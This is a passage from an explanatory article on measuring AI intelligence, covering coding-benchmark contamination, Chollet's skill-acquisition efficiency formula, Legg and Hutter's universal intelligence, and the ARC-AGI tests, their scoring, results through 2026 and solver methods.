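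OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the answers and up to 15 turns to get details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced parts of some descriptions or fixes. For one task, Gemini 3 Flash did this from the identification number alone, and its response included the line numbers of the change. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. More direct evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but that the project had introduced only in a later version.

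OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the required feature. One task had tests that a correct solution would fail.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). An automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so if that estimate is right, the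 top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests or copying could explain this. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI did not name another replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, instead of collecting them from public projects. Keeping such tasks private would make contamination less likely, but would also make it harder for outsiders to find faulty tests the way the LessWrong audit did.

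## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills

Even if a model has never seen the test questions, its developers may have trained it on millions of similar ones, or written a method for solving them into its code. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles, François Chollet argued that a benchmark should take such preparation into account. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

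### How data and built-in knowledge can buy skill

Suppose a program stores the MNIST training images and gives each new digit the label of the most similar stored image. It will make mistakes, but each extra labelled image makes a close match more likely. With unlimited images, it would label almost any digit correctly just by looking up the closest match. Chollet uses a lookup table of this kind to argue that unlimited data can produce any level of skill at a task.

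Built-in knowledge can have the same effect. IBM's engineers put a great deal of chess knowledge into Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Its victory was better evidence of its engineers' ability to solve a new problem than of its own. Chollet concludes that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of generalisation unless the evaluator also controls for data and built-in knowledge.

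### Levels of generalisation

Chollet ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its developers have fully covered | A noughts-and-crosses program with a move for every position |
| Local | New examples of a known task from a familiar source | An image classifier that labels new photographs of known objects |
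| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many fields, which share only abstract features with earlier ones | People, and possibly some other animals |

Ordinary test sets, such as those of MNIST and ImageNet, measure local generalisation. In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had not achieved broad generalisation.

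A delivery robot that copes with its first snowstorm only because its engineers wrote a routine for snow shows what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation. Developer-aware generalisation, the stricter standard used in Chollet's formula, requires the situation to be new to the developers too.

### The formula

Chollet separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. For LeNet-5, the training method and the untrained network are the system, and the trained digit reader is the skill program. The system learns during a training phase. The skill program then goes through the evaluation without any further changes. Four terms describe the set-up:

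- A task T presents situations, scores the responses and gives feedback.
- The scope is the set of tasks over which the evaluator wants to measure intelligence.
- The skill threshold θ is the score at which a skill program counts as having solved the task.
- A curriculum C is the series of situations, responses and feedback in the training phase.

The remaining quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s. It is small for a string of a trillion zeros, which a short loop can print, but enormous for a trillion random digits. H(s | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s given x as input. If x contains s, H(s | x) is close to zero.

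Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold, and S_train the shortest one that does as well as possible in training. Let M₀ be the system's state before training. The generalisation difficulty is

GD = H(S | S_train, M₀) / H(S).

Developer-aware generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that comes from neither the best training behaviour nor the system's starting state. It is near 0 if a program that works in training also passes the evaluation, and near 1 if the evaluation requires mostly unfamiliar behaviour.

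The priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start:

P = [H(S) − H(S | M₀)] / H(S).

Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing a lot about birds does not raise P for chess. Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training:

E = (1/H(S)) · Σₜ [H(S | Mₜ) − H(S | Mₜ, dataₜ)].

Here Mₜ is the system's state at step t and dataₜ is what it receives at that step. Each term measures how much the data would add to what the system already has. Anything the system fails to absorb counts again if it reappears in the data, so a slow learner accumulates more experience.

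The full measure is

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C Pr(C) · GD/(P + E)].

The sum covers the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, each weighted by its probability Pr(C). The evaluator chooses ω_T, the value of being good at task T. A system therefore scores well if it reaches a high standard on valuable tasks that differ from its training, with little prior knowledge and little practice.

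### Two systems with equal skill

In an invented example, two systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 90% of their games. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. System A's developers gave it most of the relevant tactics in advance, while system B started with little more than the general idea of a card game.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information at the start | 800 bits | 200 bits |
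| Relevant information received in training, counting repeats | 1,200 bits | 800 bits |
| Information that neither the start nor the training solution supplies | 100 bits | 600 bits |
| Priors, P | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Experience, E | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GD/(P + E) | 0.05 | 0.60 |

System A lacked 200 bits at the start but had to see them six times to absorb them. System B lacked 800 bits but needed to see them only once. With the same threshold and task value for both, B is 12 times as efficient, although both would score 90% on an ordinary benchmark. Most of the difference comes from generalisation difficulty, because A's preparation left it little to work out.

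### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter had already proposed a formula based on achievement instead of efficiency. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps track of the results can do better than that.

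The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of length halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many. A simple program that remembers which actions earned rewards would score higher by exploiting easy patterns in many environments.

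The weights are the most contested part. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this justification. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the measure is "entirely subjective" without a fixed machine. Chollet's formula also requires subjective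 choices, but they are easier to see because the evaluator has to specify the scope and the value of each task.

The two measures also treat preparation differently. Universal intelligence rewards fast learning, since an agent loses reward while it works out what to do. But an agent that starts out knowing the right actions receives at least as much reward as one that has to discover them, and the formula deducts nothing for this advantage. Legg and Hutter also deliberately leave out how much computation an agent uses. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

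### Testing abilities instead of tasks

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation includes benchmarks, contests between systems, and tests in which people try to tell a machine from a human. Ability-oriented evaluation describes a system by cognitive abilities that it can use on many tasks. *Just aware enough* (2026) explains that task-oriented evaluation suits specialised systems, which work in a known context and can be tested on the job they have to do. General systems work in many contexts, so their evaluators need to know about abilities such as reasoning or learning from examples.

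The ability-oriented approach treats learning as one ability among several, whereas Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning. The ability-oriented approach is practical for commercial models because evaluators can estimate abilities from a model's answers without knowing how much data it has used. Without that information, however, they cannot tell whether a model performs well because it learns well or because it was well prepared.

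### Quantities that nobody can compute

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but finds Chollet's mathematics unconvincing. Chollet's formula uses ratios of shortest-program lengths, which depend on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this dependence because changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to change the ratios greatly. Suppose the generalisation difficulty of a task is 1/100 in one language, and another language makes both lengths a million bits longer. The ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest.

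Evaluators could agree on one language with little built-in information, as Gurevich acknowledges. But no program can calculate H for every string, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin. Compressing a file gives only an upper limit on H. An upper limit was enough for the compression bounds on language models, because an unnecessarily long file only weakened the guarantee. In Chollet's ratios, however, overestimating H can raise or lower the result.

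Legg and Hutter, whose measure has the same problem, reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which nobody can fully check, and then use tests that look for particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Veness later built a prototype test for artificial agents, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) avoids the problem with a family of tasks built from combinations of rules. Researchers set the difficulty by choosing how many rules, and which ones, to leave out of training. The first three levels test local generalisation, and the fourth is a small step towards testing broad generalisation.

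This reply is reasonable, but it means the formula is much less precise than it appears. Two tests could both follow Chollet's definition and still rank the same systems differently because their designers approximated priors and experience in different ways. Gurevich thinks the approach doesn't really depend on the mathematics. An evaluator can still compare systems on unfamiliar tasks while keeping their priors and experience as similar as possible.

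### The choice of human priors

For comparisons with people, Chollet proposes to do this by limiting what a test requires its takers to know. Nobody can remove a person's innate knowledge, so the test should rely only on that knowledge, and developers can give the same knowledge to their machines. Chollet takes the list from research in developmental psychology on core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire soon after. It covers four areas:

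- objects, which hold together, persist and affect one another through contact
- agents, which pursue goals
- numbers, including counting and comparing small quantities
- basic geometry, such as distance, symmetry and whether one thing is inside another.

The list leaves out language and everything people learn at school. It isn't final, since the research Gurevich cites suggests a possible fifth system for representing social partners.

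Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to using people as the standard. They argue that evolution specialised humans for survival, and that people seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because ordinary chess programs beat him easily. They report that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. But this reply doesn't help much with a definition based on efficiency, because a lookup table can also perform very well with enough data.

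Chollet agrees that human intelligence is highly specialised and "general" only in a limited sense. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method is better than all others when averaged over every possible problem, so any useful measure needs a limited scope. Human tasks are a sensible choice for systems meant to work among people. The objection is therefore stronger against the word "general" than against the measure. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to measure how fast systems adapt, but they would include important tasks that people cannot do. Evaluators would have no human results to compare with on those tasks.

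*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a benchmark built from one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Limiting the priors can't rule this out, so researchers would have to check whether systems that learn the puzzles efficiently also learn other things efficiently.

### Pretraining and evolution

Defenders of language models can argue that pretraining is the counterpart of evolution. A person who learns a card game in ten minutes has a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so it may seem unfair to count a model's pretraining against it while ignoring what the person inherited.

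Chollet's formula accounts for inheritance by counting relevant innate knowledge as priors. It counts pretraining as priors if the evaluator starts measuring after pretraining, and as experience if the evaluator starts before it. This choice of starting point can change the result. Suppose the evaluator of the invented card game starts measuring after system B has finished practising. B's starting state then contains the whole solution, so P is 1 and both E and GD are 0. Its result for the game falls from 0.60 to 0, although the system and its history are the same.

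The comparison with evolution also has limits. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the pretraining text of a large language model takes up terabytes. The formula counts only relevant information, however, so the content matters more than the size. Evolution gave people no examples of algebra or computer programs, but pretraining text contains many of both. The analogy is therefore more convincing for general abilities, such as recognising patterns, than for school mathematics. Using tasks for which neither evolution nor pretraining gives much specific help would avoid most of the dispute, but such tasks are hard to find when developers keep their training data secret.

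### Skill without learning

One objection to measuring learning efficiency is that someone who wants a tax return filled in correctly has little reason to care how the system learned to do it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives a version of this objection. It counts a language model that reliably solves some class of problems as intelligent in that domain, even if the model can no longer learn, and treats the rate of learning as a separate dimension. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that focusing on learning efficiency could slow work on the accurate models that people need now, although it might also encourage better designs and reduce the advantage of companies with the most data.

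The objection is right for a stable task, where the user should look at skill. Efficiency matters when the task keeps changing. If tax rules change every year, a system that needs a few examples of each new rule may be more useful than one that needs 100,000, even if both fill in this year's forms equally well.

Chen also doubts that learning efficiency matches what people mean by intelligence. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so by this definition human intelligence would decline with age. Psychologists have long distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and skills. Chollet's definition is about fluid intelligence, so it covers only part of the everyday meaning.

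Learning curves can also cross. One student may learn faster until both have mastered 90% of a subject, after which the other learns faster. Chollet's formula handles this by fixing a skill threshold, but the choice of threshold can change which student counts as more efficient. Anyone who claims that one system learns more efficiently than another should therefore state the threshold used.

### Efficiency in data, actions, energy and money

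ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, sums up the definition on its *ARC-AGI* page with the question "how quickly can you learn new skills?" The answer depends on what the evaluator counts. Chollet's formula counts information, and the 2019 paper mentions computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives.

Measures of efficiency can rank the same systems differently. A robot trained in simulation may make millions of attempts in an afternoon, while another learns the same movement from ten attempts on real equipment after hours of calculation. The first is less efficient in actions but could be more efficient in time. A reasoning model may need only three examples of a puzzle but use a lot of test-time compute to solve it. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared cost with performance and found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor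 of more than a thousand.

A low price can also reflect more built-in knowledge. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without neural networks that solves 13.33% of one public set of ARC puzzles for about $0.000035 each. It searches for short programs that fit the examples, using pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. Its cost per puzzle doesn't include the work of designing those pattern-matchers, just as the running cost of a language model doesn't include its pretraining. No single weighting of examples, actions, joules and dollars suits every purpose, so an evaluator who combines them into one number should also report them separately.

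## The ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

Nobody can compute Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency, but a test can approximate it by setting tasks that are new to both people and machines. Chollet published the first test of this kind, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions and runs an annual competition for open-source solutions. By December 2026, AI systems had scored 91% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. How strongly these scores support claims of generalisation depends on how new the tasks were to the systems and their developers.

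### A grid puzzle, step by step

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same rule turns an input into an output. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

The invented puzzle below is smaller than most real ones. Digits stand for colours, 0 is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows.

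| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 200 / 000 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 200 |
| Example 2 | 000 / 030 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 030 |
| Example 3 | 004 / 001 / 000 | 000 / 004 / 001 |
| Test | 500 / 006 / 700 | ? |

1. In example 1, the coloured cell moves from the top row to the bottom row. Perhaps the rule flips the grid top to bottom, or perhaps coloured cells fall.
2. Flipping cannot explain example 2, because it would leave a cell in the middle row where it was.
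3. In example 3, two cells share a column and end up stacked, so a falling cell stops when it lands on another.
4. In the test grid, the 5 lands on the 7 and the 6 drops to the bottom row. The answer is 000 / 500 / 706.

Solving an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes only core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and block one another. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing the answer to one doesn't give away the next. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

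ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A puzzle may require several rules in sequence, or contain symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to infer. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a small square move left, steer it into a shape and notice that a barrier elsewhere has disappeared. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

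A grid puzzle shows all the evidence at the start, whereas the player of a game has to choose actions to get any evidence, and has to guess the goal as well as the rules. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats this exploration and goal-setting as part of intelligence, alongside modelling and planning.

The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games. They also checked that their own games differed enough from each other. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games probably shared too much. This test is a practical version of the shortest-program idea in Chollet's formula.

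### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three sets. The 25 public games show people and developers the format. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. It keeps the remaining 55 fully private for the competition, where entries run without internet access. ARC-AGI-2 similarly has 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles.

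In ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. Tuning a system to the public games should therefore help less on the hidden ones than it does in ARC-AGI-2, where the public and private puzzles are more alike.

A public score alone proves very little. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made. The foundation's official leaderboard excludes public scores.

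### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs to complete each level of an unfamiliar game. If the human baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = (h/a)²,

up to a maximum. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)² = 1%. One that takes 20 scores 25%, although it was half as efficient as the baseline. The designers squared the ratio to penalise systems that find a solution by trying everything. To save money, official runs also stop an AI after five times the baseline, so the AI that needed 100 actions would have to stop at 50 and would score nothing.

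Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result. In April 2026 the foundation changed it to the median among the people who completed the level, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In at least one level, players could not have known that an early choice would rule out the shortest solution, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. If five people finished a level in 8, 10, 16, 20 and 30 actions, the baseline would rise from 10 to 16, and an AI that took 20 would score 64% instead of 25%. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so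 that a strong player could make up for one weak level. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a point.

The foundation says that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. More than 450 members of the public took part in the tests. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed that level, so it describes successful players rather than the average person.

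### Results from 2020 to 2026

The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5%. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough high score by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Larger language models without this kind of reasoning had made little progress, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that they still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

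Scores fell each time the foundation released a harder version, and then rose faster than before.

| Date | System | Hidden test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 62.7% |
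| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs, competition winner | ARC-AGI-3, private | 72.56% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of play, together with the models' reasoning. The two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed the local effect of an action but drew a false conclusion from it about how the game worked, so misreading the screen does not fully explain why the early models failed.

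GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The foundation announced the 2026 competition results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for the Grand Prize. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first, as EconoTimes also reports in *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). No one has won the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3. Among commercial models, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with its reasoning preserved, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

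### How solvers handle the grid puzzles

The 2020 winner used program search. Its developer wrote a library of simple operations on grids, and the solver tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into the right output. For the puzzle with the falling cells, the library might contain "flip", "recolour" and "drop". The method works only if the right operations are in the library and the combination is short enough to find, so part of the skill comes from the person who chose the operations.

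Program search can still complement neural networks. Case and Danger combined their solver, which has no neural network, with the 2025 winner's solver, and the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Each solver had presumably solved some puzzles that the other missed.

Test-time training produced the best competition results of 2024 and 2025. The solver takes a network already trained on many puzzles and trains it a little further on the examples from the puzzle it has to solve. Three examples are very little data, so teams make more by altering them. Swapping colours throughout a puzzle, for instance, gives new grids that follow the same rule. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, combined test-time training with a large number of artificial puzzles and a model with 4 billion parameters. Its entry cost about $0.20 per puzzle.

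Chollet and colleagues see test-time training as one form of a refinement loop, which improves a candidate solution repeatedly in response to feedback. Other solvers refine programs instead of weights:

1. A language model proposes several rules, as computer code or in plain English.
2. The solver applies each rule to the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. The model revises the most promising rules in the light of their errors, and the solver tests them again.

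The rule "flip the grid" would pass example 1 of the invented puzzle but fail example 2, and the position of the misplaced cell would help the model correct the rule. The extra attempts can be expensive. The company Poetiq built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

Some much smaller systems don't use language models. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million parameters. It starts with a draft answer and a set of internal numbers that serve as working memory. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working memory several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then updates the draft. Its first draft for the invented puzzle might leave the 5 in the top row, for example, and a later round could move it down. The model solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1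 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) raised these scores to 50.0% and 8.3%.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still. For each puzzle, it trains a randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone and looks for the shortest description of the grids. A single rule that explains all the examples usually takes fewer bits than a record of every cell. The compression bounds on test error rely on the same preference for short descriptions. CompressARC solved 20% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card.

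A system can therefore solve some of the puzzles with very little experience. CompressARC still has priors, because its network has some of the symmetries of grids built in. The tiny networks also score far below the best systems. Faisal reports that a larger network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026.

### How agents learn the games

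The system that won a 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 mostly explored. Its network learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and the system tried those actions in search of a winning combination. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Such a system may eventually complete a level, but the squared scoring formula gives it little credit.

Many later agents write a small program that imitates the game. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes the procedure:

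1. The agent reduces the screen to a few facts that matter, such as the position of the player's piece and which barriers are open.
2. It writes code that predicts how each action would change those facts.
3. After each real action, it compares the prediction with what happened and corrects the code if they differ.
4. Once the predictions are reliable, it searches inside its own program for a series of actions that should win, and then plays them.

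ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the real game, so an agent can search through thousands of plans in its imitation of the game and make ten real moves. Using this method with GPT-5.5, the NVIDIA agent scored 50.2% on the public games. GPT-5.5's official score was 0.43%, although that was on the harder semi-private games.

In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further with a similar method in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their 99% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the public games and because the team used another model to replay any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. This favours lucky runs, as does publishing only the best of several chatbot variants.

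The competition is a stricter test, because entries must play hidden games in nine hours on a single graphics processor. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), Tufa Labs won the first milestone, in June, with a score of 1.21%. Its final entry scored 72.56%.

An agent may not need a full imitation of each game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses with short series of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which remain available after the model has run out of room for its earlier notes. The model's weights are not updated on the test games, so everything it finds out about a game has to be in the files or in its current input. This agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, and a related system that writes and checks programs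 scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2.

Frieder credits these results to many choices working together. One was to fit an open model with 176 billion parameters onto the permitted hardware by removing parts of it and storing much of the rest with three bits per number. The score therefore reflects engineering as well as the model's ability to learn. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs found hand-made tools lowered the June entry's score, while better base models helped.

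GPT-6 Astra invented something like a game model without being told to. Its notes included shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to change the lengths of two mechanisms. When it could also run code, it wrote a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another to handle moving patrols.

### The expectation about action efficiency

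Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, since even a system that won a game might need far more exploration than a person. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, in that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it has learned how a game works.

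The original baseline, the second-best player, would have been harder to beat, but Astra saved half the actions on average, which leaves a wide margin. It is fair to conclude that Astra needs less experience of these games than people do, but not that it learns more efficiently in every sense. The action count leaves out the computation between moves and pretraining, which Chollet's formula would include as either priors or experience. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved.

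### Knowledge-dependent overfitting

Hidden test sets were supposed to make ARC-AGI scores hard to inflate. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models bypassed this protection, "accidentally or intentionally", on the first two versions. A developer can prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing them if the public ones are similar enough. The model can generate millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check its answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The hidden puzzles will then resemble ones the model has trained on, which is an extreme case of training on the test task.

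The ARC Prize Foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers, so it must have seen ARC-AGI material in training. This is unsurprising for a well-known public dataset. It doesn't show how much the exposure helped, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect.

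The problem is less serious for ARC-AGI-3, because practising on the public games helps less with hidden games that use other mechanics. The semi-private score of 99.9% is therefore better evidence of generalisation than a similar score on ARC-AGI-2. At a minimum, Astra can work out the rules and goals of games it has not played, which no public model could do reliably in March.

It is less clear that the games were new to its developers in Chollet's sense. OpenAI had about six months with the public games and a full description of the format, and could have built thousands of similar games. The official leaderboard is meant for systems without special preparation, but the foundation can't enforce this because it has no way to check what a company trains on.

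### What a saturated ARC-AGI-3 leaves open

The ARC Prize Foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it repeated this after Astra's result. The test's games have fixed rules, a definite way to win and a small set of actions, while most work outside them has none of these. The foundation still regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, which seems right.

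It took about five years for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, but about six months for one to do well on ARC-AGI-3. This could be because models are getting better at learning unfamiliar things in general, or because developers are getting faster at preparing them for each new format.

Scores from the first days of a new format can help to separate general ability from preparation, because nobody has had time to prepare. In March 2026, models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that they had little general ability to learn such games. But those scores also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI later tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

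The foundation plans to release the next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas and not only known ones. This may be hard to reconcile with the earlier tests. In December 2024 Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Many people would struggle to come up with a new idea on demand. If people also do badly on ARC-AGI-4, a model's low score will no longer indicate something that people can do and machines cannot.

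## Setting the conditions of a test

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights and the same hidden games, but different harnesses. A score measures a model together with its harness, its tools, the computation it could use and the number of tries it had. Changing one of these conditions can affect the result more than changing the model.

### What a model keeps between moves

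A language model keeps no memory between requests, so its only information about the game so far is what the harness puts into its input. ARC Prize's two harnesses include different information.

The standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. It carries forward the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it also preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier requests and shortens long conversations by summarising them, a process called compaction.

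Suppose a model infers that a barrier opened because a square touched a cross, and plans to try a second cross next. The provider adapter keeps that reasoning available for the next move, while the standard harness keeps it only if the model wrote it down.

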